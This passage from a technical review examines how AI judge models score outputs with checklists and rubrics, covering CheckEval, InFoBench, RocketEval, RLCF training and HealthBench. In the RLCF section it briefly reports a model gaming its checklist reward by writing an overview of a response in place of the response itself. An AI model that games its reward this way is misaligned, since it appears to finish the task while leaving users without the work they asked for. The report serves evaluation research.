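Lee et al. anticipated part of this objection. If CheckEval's agreement is higher only because it has two possible answers, then turning G-Eval's ratings into two values should close the gap. They tried this with two cut-offs, one counting 4 and 5 as high and the other counting 3 as high too.

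Across all 12 judges on SummEval, G-Eval's kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.28 with either cut-off, still well below CheckEval's 0.48, so the number of possible answers doesn't explain the whole difference there. On Topical-Chat, G-Eval's kappa rose from 0.34 to 0.38 or 0.39, depending on the cut-off, compared with 0.45 for CheckEval.

Lee et al. conclude that a large gap remains between CheckEval and two-valued G-Eval for every group of judges, but the kappa results on Topical-Chat don't support this. For the three judges that best matched human ratings, kappa was 0.58 with two-valued G-Eval and 0.57 with CheckEval. For the small models, the two methods scored the same. The test also doesn't address the pooling problem, since two-valued G-Eval still gives only one answer per dimension for each text.

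The results also cast doubt on the alpha values. For the best three judges on SummEval, two-valued G-Eval has an alpha of 0.07 and a kappa of 0.47. When three judges each give all 1,600 summaries one of two values, the two coefficients should differ by about 0.0001. This suggests an error, or an unexplained difference in how Lee et al. calculated alpha for G-Eval. It is safer to rely on the kappas, because the main reported gain of 0.45 depends on those alphas.

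An alpha of 0.09 also looks low compared with agreement on ratings in other work. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judge models rated SummEval's summaries from 0 to 5. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings, was 0.57, compared with 0.93 for human raters. This is only a rough comparison with the alpha because the judges and the coefficient are different.

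A better test would measure agreement on each question separately and on the final scores. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), which compares people and models applying a checklist to published studies, reports kappa for each question and a rank correlation for the studies' total scores.

There is some evidence that checklists also raise agreement on final scores. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, first had judges score answers on a few abstract dimensions. The Spearman correlation between judges' scores was 0.35, and it rose to 0.82 when all the judges used the same fixed checklist for each question. Pooling can't explain the rise, because this is a correlation between scores. The researchers had not yet compared the scores with those of human experts, so this is evidence that checklists make judges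 more consistent, but not that they make them more accurate.

### When people answer the checklist

Lee et al. also had three people with doctoral-level training in computer science answer the questions themselves. They answered the full checklists for 20 summaries to compare their scores with the original ratings, and the relevance checklist for 100 summaries to measure their agreement.

On relevance, agreement was 0.53 among the people, 0.88 among the three large judge models, and 0.49 when people and models were treated as one group. The people found many of the questions debatable. The models gave much the same answers as one another, but those answers often differed from the people's.

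Relevance is also the dimension on which agreement among judges is the weakest evidence of accuracy. The 12 judges agreed more on relevance than on any other dimension, with a kappa of 0.76, but most of them matched the experts' ratings less closely with CheckEval than with G-Eval. On coherence, the kappa was only 0.42, yet the correlation with the experts was the highest. Questions about terminology might produce this pattern, because a judge can easily check whether a summary uses the source's key terms, but using them doesn't necessarily make the summary good.

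In a separate study, three annotators assessed the questions themselves. They also agreed least about which questions belonged under relevance, giving the same verdict on 57% of them, compared with 69% to 73% for the other dimensions.

### Judges that are consistent and wrong

Later studies separate consistency from accuracy more directly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judge models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92%. But the Pearson correlation with the average human score was only 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen, and Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average.

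Noise in the human scores can't explain this, because the nine raters' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. But the judges were small models from 2024, and it is easier for a model to repeat its own score than to match another model's.

Newer and larger judge models also agreed with one another more than with people in a study of legal reasoning. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three judge models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) evaluated the analyses. They answered yes/no questions, such as whether each of four required steps was present, and rated how thorough each step was.

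The models agreed with one another more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students). The models' correlations with the students' consensus were between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the students' ratings were so inconsistent. If we take 0.09 as the reliability of one student's ratings, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then reach a correlation of only about 0.48, by the square-root rule that Uto describes. The models fell short of that, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the raw figures. They also ranked the three prompts that Raina and colleagues compared in the same order as the students did, for both thoroughness and conciseness.

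*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shows that several judges can agree on a wrong answer. The study compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On all seven datasets with ordered rating levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For replies from Topical-Chat, the average weighted kappa was 0.65 between judges and 0.53 between judges and labels. For essays by language learners, the figures were 0.38 and 0.18.

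The researchers then took the 84 wrong answers in which Jev was most confident, 12 from each dataset. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. A user who trusted an answer because four judges agreed on it would have been misled in nearly all of these cases. No panel that combined the judges' verdicts was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

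Some of these "wrong" answers are open to dispute. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items labelled by several people, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about, so the judges may have shared a defensible view. But the judges also repeated Jev's errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

Agreement among judges can still help find badly written questions. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) scores each question by how often several judges give the same answer, and drops the questions with low scores. On JudgmentBench, one of its test sets, this raised agreement with human labels from 0.60 to 0.74 without using any of those labels. The judges were also too lenient, answering "yes" 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people. Dropping the questions they disagreed on didn't fully correct this, because it can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

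With concrete criteria, judges can be consistent and accurate. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for designing software specifications, collected nine model judgements on each of 39,698 combinations of a response and a criterion. Fleiss' kappa for the yes/no verdicts was 0.84. Two people also checked 852 of the combinations. Their kappa with each other was 0.75, and the average kappa between a single model judgement and a person was 0.74. On the 763 where the two people agreed, the majority of the models gave the same verdict as them 96% of the time.

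These kappas pool many criteria, so they may all be too high, but pooling affects both 0.75 and 0.74, so the comparison between them is fair. The comparison covers only 28 responses and two reviewers. Still, 852 human answers were enough to test whether the answers the models agreed on were right, which the models' agreement on nearly 40,000 items could not show.

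## Checklists written for each prompt, and when they help

CheckEval uses the same 23 questions to evaluate the coherence of every summary in SummEval, which is possible because every text is a news summary. People ask chatbots for many different things, so a question that matters for one request may be meaningless for another. Several methods therefore generate a new checklist for each prompt, with questions based on what the user asked for rather than on a general dimension such as coherence.

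Suppose the housing office asks a model for a notice about Tuesday's water shutdown. The notice must be under 80 words, give the start and end times, be polite, and end with the office's phone number. The four constraints become four questions, here with invented answers for two notices:

| Question | Weight | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it under 80 words? | 30 | Yes | No |
| Does it give the start and end times? | 100 | No | Yes |
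| Is the tone polite? | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it end with the office's phone number? | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Share of "yes" answers | | 75% | 75% |
| Weighted score | | 60% | 88% |

The simple share gives both notices the same score, although tenants would much rather have B. Some methods have a language model give each question a weight from 0 to 100. Notice A then scores (30 + 40 + 80) / 250, or 60%. Neither the simple share nor the weighted score would change if a notice included a made-up reason for the shutdown, because no question covers that.

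### InFoBench: questions written by experts

Experts wrote the questions in *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), which has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. About half the instructions are easy and come from earlier research, with fewer than three questions each on average. The researchers wrote the harder half themselves, with about six questions each, and a second expert checked every item. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. The marking is strict, so if even one review has two sentences, the answer for that whole requirement is "no".

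A model's score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions in the whole benchmark, so instructions with more questions have more influence. A model that meets all 3 requirements of one instruction and 4 of the 8 in another scores 7/11, or 64%, while the average of its scores on the two instructions would be 75%.

To test the method, Qin and colleagues had three experts judge five models' responses to 50 instructions. The experts first rated each response from 1 to 5 and then answered the yes/no questions. For every pair of responses, Qin and colleagues worked out which one each expert had scored higher under each method, or whether they tied. Fleiss' kappa among the experts was 0.28 with ratings and 0.53 with questions. This item-level agreement between people is better evidence than CheckEval's pooled figures, because the ratings and the questions both lead to the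 same three possible verdicts on the same pairs. However, the experts always answered the questions second, when they already knew the texts, and this may have helped them agree.

The researchers then gave the questions to GPT-4, and 89% of its answers matched the experts' majority, compared with 84% for crowd workers. This agreement on individual questions is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always said "yes" might have done nearly as well. GPT-4 itself answered "yes" 78% to 89% of the time when it later scored six newer models. In the more informative comparison of pairs, GPT-4 reached the same verdict as the experts on 59% of pairs and reversed their preference on only 3%. On the remaining 38%, either GPT-4 or the experts saw a tie where the other saw a winner. GPT-4 cost $19 for the 50 instructions, and the experts' time cost about $1,400.

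### TICK and WildBench: questions written by models

Writing 2,250 questions by hand is slow, and impossible for requests nobody has seen yet. TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write the checklist from the instruction alone, with a prompt that asks for two to eight questions. The score is the share of "yes" answers. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) credit Cook and colleagues with showing that such checklists bring judge models closer to human ratings.

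Zhou and Tan rebuilt TICK in AutoChecklist, a software library that puts ten published checklist methods behind one interface. GPT-5 mini wrote the questions and GPT-5 answered them for 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a dataset that marks one response in each pair as the better one. The better response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 15. This is a good item-level result, and it shows that the scores are sensible. It doesn't show whether the checklist improved them, because the test didn't include GPT-5 judging the same pairs without a checklist.

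*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the questions differently, as a guide for the judge model. It contains 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote 5 to 10 questions for each request, and people reviewed them. The judge reads the checklist, describes the response's strengths and weaknesses, and then gives a score from 1 to 10. In a second version, it compares the response with one from a baseline model and rates it much better, slightly better, equal, slightly worse or much worse. The judge doesn't tally answers to the questions, so a reader can't recalculate the score from them.

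WildBench closely matches human judgement, but only at the level of whole models. Lin and colleagues compared its results for 14 models with the ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. The Pearson correlation was 0.94 for the 1-to-10 scores and 0.97 for the comparisons. Much of this agreement doesn't depend on the checklists. In an experiment that removed them from the prompt, the correlation for the 1-to-10 scores fell from 0.925 to 0.905. A difference of 0.02 on so few models is weak evidence that checklists help, and it doesn't show whether they improve verdicts on individual answers.

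### RocketEval: a large model writes, a small model answers

GPT-4 Turbo can probably work out what a good answer needs, which may be why the checklists added so little. A small model might benefit more. *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) first looked at where small judges go wrong. When Qwen2 1.5B, a very small model, wrote its own analysis before scoring, it agreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only 36% of comparisons between WildBench answers. When it was given an analysis by GPT-4o instead, it agreed on 58%, close to the 61% agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. The small model could use an analysis to score answers but couldn't produce a useful one itself.

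In RocketEval, GPT-4o writes 5 to 10 questions once for each prompt, and a small model then answers them for any number of responses. Small judges' answers to later questions depend on their earlier answers, so RocketEval asks each question separately. Small judges also answer inconsistently. When Wei and colleagues asked Qwen2 1.5B the same questions three times, its answers differed on more than half of them. RocketEval therefore uses the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

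In the water notice example, suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on three questions and 0.55 on politeness. A tally would score the notice 4/4, and RocketEval would score it (3 × 0.95 + 0.55) / 4 = 0.85. If the politeness probability fell to 0.45, the tally would drop by 25 percentage points and RocketEval's score by only 2.5.

Wei and colleagues also tried six fixed questions, on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. These are some of the results:

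| Judge | Item level: own analysis | Item level: fixed questions | Item level: RocketEval | System level: own analysis | System level: fixed questions | System level: RocketEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
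| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% | 0.13 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

The item-level figures are the share of MT-Bench comparisons on which the judge and a person gave the same verdict (better, worse or tied). Random guessing would agree with a person on 33%, two people agreed on 65%, and GPT-4o agreed with people on 67%. The system-level figures are Spearman correlations between the judge's ranking of 12 models and Chatbot Arena's. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.98.

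Qwen2.5 1.5B went from guessing to almost the level at which people agree with each other. Llama 3.2 1B gained nothing, so a judge still needs some minimum ability to answer the checklist questions. Mistral-Nemo's system-level lead over GPT-4o is not meaningful, since with 12 models it amounts to ordering one more pair of neighbours correctly. The savings are more important. Wei and colleagues estimate that running WildBench 1,000 times would cost $3,400 with GPT-4o as the judge and $71 with Llama 3 8B, including GPT-4o's fee for writing the checklists.

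Some of the improvement comes from GPT-4o's knowledge. For a question about the 15th day after Christmas, GPT-4o wrote a checklist item that checks for the answer "Jan 9 2025", so the small judge only has to look for that date. If GPT-4o had worked out the wrong date, every correct response would have lost a point.

### Do the questions need to fit the prompt?

At the item level, the fixed questions did much worse than RocketEval's for nearly every judge. But there were only six fixed questions, all very broad and much less detailed than the lists CheckEval builds.

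Zhou and Tan compared the two approaches more evenly, on peer review. They collected 100 reviews from ICLR 2019, a machine learning conference, with the authors' replies, and scored each reply with four kinds of checklist. A language model wrote two of them separately for each review. The other two were the same for every reply, one derived from general dimensions and one from collected observations. They then tested whether the scores predicted which reviewers would change their rating of the paper. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a reply followed by a rating change scores higher than one that wasn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The checklists written for each review reached 0.59 and 0.53, and the shared ones 0.67 and 0.63. With only 100 replies, these differences could be due to chance, but tailoring the questions brought no large benefit here. Replies to reviews all have much the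 same purpose, so a shared list may already cover what matters.

BinEval, the method in *Ask, Don't Judge*, lies between the two. A language model turns the task description into yes/no questions, and a judge answers each one separately for every output. The paper reports that BinEval matched or beat UniEval and G-Eval on SummEval, Topical-Chat and QAGS, with its best results on factual consistency. CheckEval also helped most judges on QAGS, so questions may suit fact-checking especially well. BinEval's scores were spread out more like human scores, with fewer texts bunched at the top of the scale. The researchers also used the failed questions to rewrite the prompts that produced the outputs.

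### Six kinds of checklist and eight judges

Furuhashi and colleagues tested an assumption behind all these methods, which is that a judge does better with a checklist than without one. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways:

- The baseline prompt asks for precise yes/no questions about the requirements of the task.
- "Specify" also tells GPT-4o to consider what the expected answer would be.
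- Two versions ask for half as many questions as the baseline produced, or one and a half times as many.
- "Self-refine" has GPT-4o criticise and rewrite the baseline checklist.
- "Ticking" uses TICK's prompt without its examples.

The eight judges ranged from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They chose the better response in 885 pairs, mostly from the LLMBar dataset, and rated 250 InFoBench answers from 1 to 5. When given a checklist, a judge answered each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and then gave its own overall verdict.

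The researchers suspected that checklists matter only when a judge is unsure. They ran each judge ten times without a checklist and added one only if the verdicts disagreed enough. For example, if a judge prefers one response in seven runs and the other in three, the disagreement is 3, and the judge gets a checklist when the threshold is 3 or lower. For ratings, they measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ten scores.

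In pairwise comparison, this selective use produced statistically significant gains in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. The gains depended far more on the judge than on the checklist:

| Judge | Checklist types with a significant gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Mistral Small 24B, Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 6 each |

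Size doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemma 2 9B always gained and the larger Gemma 2 model never did. A user would have to test their own judge and choose one threshold in advance, whereas Furuhashi and colleagues tried five.

For ratings from 1 to 5, none of the 48 combinations improved significantly. The test was weaker, with 250 answers instead of 885 pairs, so it could have missed small gains.

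No method of writing checklists was best for every judge in both pairwise comparison and rating. In pairwise comparison, "Specify" was best for GPT-4o and "Ticking" for three of the open models. In rating, "Specify" was best for GPT-4o and worst for Gemma 2 9B. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges in pairwise comparison, so checklists helped most judges there, though often only slightly.

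These results are less favorable to small judges than RocketEval's, possibly because the two studies used the checklist answers differently. RocketEval calculates the score from separate answers, but Furuhashi and colleagues let the judge form its own verdict after reading the whole checklist, so a weak model can weigh the answers badly. RocketEval's biggest gains also came from models much smaller than any that Furuhashi and colleagues tested.

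### Bad questions or inconsistent people?

Furuhashi and colleagues then looked for the questions that made scores less accurate. With Qwen2.5 7B as the judge, they took checklists that had moved its scores away from the human ones and removed one question at a time. This brought the score closer to the human score in 42% of cases on LLMBar and 41% on InFoBench, but most of the changes were tiny. Small random changes would also often bring the score closer, so many of these questions were probably neither helpful nor harmful.

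The researchers read the 204 questions that most lowered agreement with human ratings and found 87% of them perfectly reasonable. For InFoBench, experts had already written questions for the same instructions. The generated questions that lowered agreement were more like the experts' questions than those that raised it. Of the 102 that lowered it most, 75 (74%) had a counterpart among the experts' questions, compared with 29 of the 56 that raised it (52%).

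Furuhashi and colleagues mainly blame the human ratings. People may say that an answer should meet a requirement and then ignore it when they give an overall score. The ratings in InFoBench are inconsistent, and Qin and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.28. If an expert gives 5 out of 5 to a letter that is well over the word limit, a judge that checks the limit will correctly disagree with the expert.

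That can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened on LLMBar, where the human raters agreed more than 90% of the time. The researchers considered 85 of the 102 most harmful questions there reasonable too. Something must have been wrong with the questions or with how the judge used them.

One of the study's examples suggests that a checklist can make a judge less accurate when its questions are relevant but require more than the user requested. A user asks which programming language a line of code is written in. The human score for the response was 5, and Qwen2.5 7B also gave it 5 without a checklist. The checklist covers whether the response recognises the "printf" function as characteristic of C, and whether it recognises the syntax as typical of C-style languages. With these questions, the judge's score fell. The user asked only for the name of the language, but a response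 that correctly says only "C" would fail both questions.

A small judge may also answer a good question wrongly. Furuhashi and colleagues removed questions but didn't compare the judge's answers with people's answers to the same questions. That comparison would separate the explanations. Suppose the judge answers "no" for a response that people gave full marks. If people also answer "no", the question conflicts with their ratings. If they answer "yes", the judge's answer is wrong.

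### When checklists help scoring and harm comparison

A study of images, video and audio found nearly the opposite pattern. For Pu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Anything*, five judge models rated responses from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, with and without a checklist for each prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the checklists and people edited them. In "understanding" tasks the response is text, such as a description of a video, and in "generation" tasks it is usually a picture, a video or a sound. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human ones, without and then with a checklist:

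| Judge | Rating, understanding | Pairs, understanding | Rating, generation | Pairs, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 → 42.0 | 61.2 → 60.8 | 31.8 → 30.6 | 52.6 → 30.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 → 54.6 | 60.5 → 70.6 | 32.0 → 41.8 | 54.7 → 53.8 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 33.5 → 43.5 | 58.1 → 64.5 | 33.3 → 38.4 | 52.1 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.2 → 40.3 | 58.1 → 53.9 | 31.2 → 35.2 | 52.2 → 50.2 |
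| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 35.8 → 39.5 | 57.5 → 56.2 | 30.0 → 36.0 | 47.0 → 48.5 |

All these figures are item-level. Ratings improved in nine of ten cases, but comparisons got worse in six of ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained the most, perhaps partly because it drafted the questions.

Pu and colleagues attribute the losses to criteria that don't fit the task, such as coherence for a sound effect, where it means little. When two responses did equally well on such criteria, the judges tended to call a tie, while people chose the one they preferred overall. Such ties happen easily, as with the two water notices, which each got three "yes" answers out of four. Comparisons may have improved on LLMBar because every pair has a definite winner and the pairs mostly test whether a response follows the instruction, which checklists are good at checking.

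GPT-4o's accuracy on video editing fell from 78% to 3% for another reason. Pu and colleagues found that it described details that were not in the responses. Checklists also misled better judges. One checklist question was whether an image of a gun avoided harmful content. Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the gun itself as harmful and marked the response down, although the user had asked for a gun.

### Long documents

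A chatbot's answer is usually short enough for a judge to hold against a list of questions. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on documents that averaged more than 9,000 tokens, or roughly 7,000 English words. They tested each judge with and without a rubric for the task, using expert judgements as the standard. These are averages over eight judge setups, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.6, and count how often a judge ordered two documents as the experts did:

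| Task | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 54.8% | 70.8% |
| Research reports, original layout | 41.8% | 47.9% |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 51.6% | 47.6% |
| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% |

With the rubric, all eight judges improved on the plain-text reports, and all eight got worse on medical insight and the content of surveys. The rubric did help with structure on the same surveys. A judge can check a survey's organisation against a list, but judging its content takes knowledge of the field that a list of criteria doesn't supply.

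A long response can also appear to satisfy almost any criterion. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response is about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on simulation software and related topics, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A question such as "Does the response discuss the orientation of the molecule?" would get a "yes", so a useful checklist would need a question about whether the response solves the user's problem.

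### Training models to satisfy checklists

Developers can also use checklist scores to train a model, by rewarding it for answers that pass more of the questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, or RLCF:

1. Four small models answer each of 130,000 real user requests, which produces answers of varying quality.
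2. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, reads the answers and lists the ways a response could fail, as yes/no questions with weights from 0 to 100.
3. The model in training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, writes two new answers to each request. The larger model scores them from 0 to 100 on every question, averaging 25 attempts. Where a program can check a requirement, such as a minimum number of commas, its result counts for half.
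4. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question. They then train the model to make the answer with the higher weighted score more likely, and the other one less likely.

RLCF was the only method tested that improved the model on all five benchmarks. The fairest comparison is with a version that also averaged 25 scores from the same larger model but used no checklist. ArmoRM is a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer.

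| Training signal | InFoBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1 | 77.3 |
| Overall score from the larger model | 76.1 | 75.2 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Checklists (RLCF) | 84.1 | 78.6 |

The checklists improved the model and the overall scores made it slightly worse, so the gain came from the questions themselves. But InFoBench is itself a set of checklists, and IFEval consists of constraints a program can verify, such as word counts, so a model trained to satisfy listed requirements should do well on both. RLCF raised the model's win rate by only about 3 points on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers to difficult user requests. On AlpacaEval, another test of overall preference, training with the reward model Skywork did much better than RLCF.

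In early experiments, the researchers also saw the model learn to satisfy the questions without doing the task, sometimes by writing a general overview of the response it should have given. For the water notice, it might say that the notice will politely state the start and end times and close with the phone number. A lenient judge could tick every box even though the text doesn't give tenants the times or the number.

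The researchers responded by adding a general question to every checklist about whether the response addresses the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone. This question has the maximum weight of 100. On the water notice's checklist, the overview would now score at most 250/350, or 71%. A real notice whose only flaw was its length would score 320/350, or 91%, so training would favour it over the overview.

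## HealthBench and MedHELM: criteria written and checked by clinicians

Unlike the housing office, which knew what its water notice had to contain, someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually doesn't know what a good answer contains. An answer can do everything they asked and still harm them, so someone with medical training has to decide what counts as quality.

Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. Stanford researchers released MedHELM, a medical extension of HELM, in the same month. It covers a list of tasks that clinicians checked, and judge models rate all its open-ended answers on the same three dimensions.

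### Points for and against an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and the benchmark has 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good answer should do, and negative ones describe errors and dangerous advice. A judge model, originally GPT-4.1, decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The score is:

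score = points for all the criteria the answer meets / total of the positive points available

In this invented conversation, a woman writes that her father's face has drooped and his speech has been slurred for 20 minutes. She asks whether he should sleep it off.

| Criterion | Axis | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | Completeness | +10 | Met | Met | Not met |
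| Tells her to note when the symptoms began | Completeness | +5 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Explains that these can be signs of a stroke | Accuracy | +5 | Met | Met | Met |
| Recommends giving him aspirin at home | Accuracy | −8 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Score | | | 7/20 = 0.35 | 15/20 = 0.75 | −3/20 = −0.15 |

An answer loses points for meeting a negative criterion. Aspirin can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding, so answer A loses 8 points for recommending it. It still gets a positive score, because it earns more points for its good advice than it loses for the dangerous advice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, calls this kind of scoring compensatory and uses a threshold instead.

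Research groups differ in how they average negative scores like C's. The open-source version of the test described in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* includes them unchanged and adjusts the mean only if it falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, raise each negative score to 0 before averaging. The three answers above average 0.32 by the first method and 0.37 by the second.

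An omission can also count twice. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a medical assistant, give an example in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding after treatment. The assistant didn't say to call for help, so it missed a criterion worth 10 points and incurred a 10-point penalty for failing to send the user to emergency care. It earned 7 points for mentioning fluids and none of the 8 for specifying a dose, so it scored −3 out of 25 on these four criteria. The omission lowered the score by 20 points, although no criterion is worth more than 10.

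### What the themes and axes revealed

OpenAI breaks the overall score down by theme and by axis. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals, global health or responding under uncertainty, and each criterion belongs to one of five axes. According to Inspect Evals, completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, context awareness for 16%, communication quality for 8% and instruction following for 4%. Context awareness includes asking for information the user left out.

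In the stroke example, answers A and B both score 10/15, or 0.67, for completeness. For accuracy, B scores 5/5 and A scores (5 − 8)/5, or −0.6. The overall scores show that A is worse, and the axis scores show that the problem is a medical error.

The overall score says little about communication, because so few of the criteria concern it. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and tested 18 models, most of them current. These are some of the results:

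| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Completeness | Context awareness | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Mean of all 18 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-6-Luna and gpt-oss-120b score almost the same overall, but GPT-6-Luna explains things clearly and leaves a lot out, while gpt-oss-120b gives fuller answers that often don't fit the user's situation.

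Across the 18 models, the ranking by communication had a Kendall's τ of only 0.33 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for the axes that depend on medical knowledge. Some of that difference may be noise, since only 75 of the 1,022 criteria are about communication.

Context awareness was the weakest axis, and this is an old problem. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the first models tested on HealthBench had high average scores but were unreliable in emergencies and in asking for missing context. The quality of their answers also varied. OpenAI measured the quality of a model's least helpful response, and the survey puts the drop in this worst case at about a third.

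### The judge model against the physicians

HealthBench depends on the judge model's verdicts, so OpenAI compared them with physicians' verdicts on 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations and had been endorsed by several physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave.

The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "met" and "not met". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of the true cases it finds. Macro F1 gives a low score to a judge that always gives the verdict "met". Such a judge would be right about 77% of the time, because about 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

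GPT-4.1, the judge, scored 0.71. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme, so the judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. Matching physicians' agreement is a modest standard, because they were split on 22.5% of the cases. Most cases had only two physicians, so there was often no majority to settle a disagreement.

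The comparison also leaves out the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, which make up nearly all of the 48,562. Hisada and colleagues tested judges on 997 verdicts on such criteria. Their best judge, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, reached an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.76 between two physicians. However, the judge had an easier target, because the study compared its verdicts with answers settled by a further review, but compared the physicians' first opinions with each other.

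Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they are, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Clearer conversations would therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because these categories of uncertainty explain about 3% of its variation.

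Changing the judge can change the scores considerably. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, Inspect Evals reports 0.21 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with the 0.02 OpenAI published. On the full benchmark, OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The low score rose and the high one fell, as they would if the cheaper judge made more random errors. Both replications used only 250 conversations, but the gaps are large enough that it is unwise to compare HealthBench scores from different judges.

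### HealthBench Professional

Newer models soon did very well on parts of HealthBench. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning scored 96% on the consensus criteria and 67% on the full benchmark, where GPT-4o had scored 32%. In April 2026 the company released *HealthBench Professional*, which covers the work clinicians bring to ChatGPT: consultations about patients, writing and documentation, and medical research.

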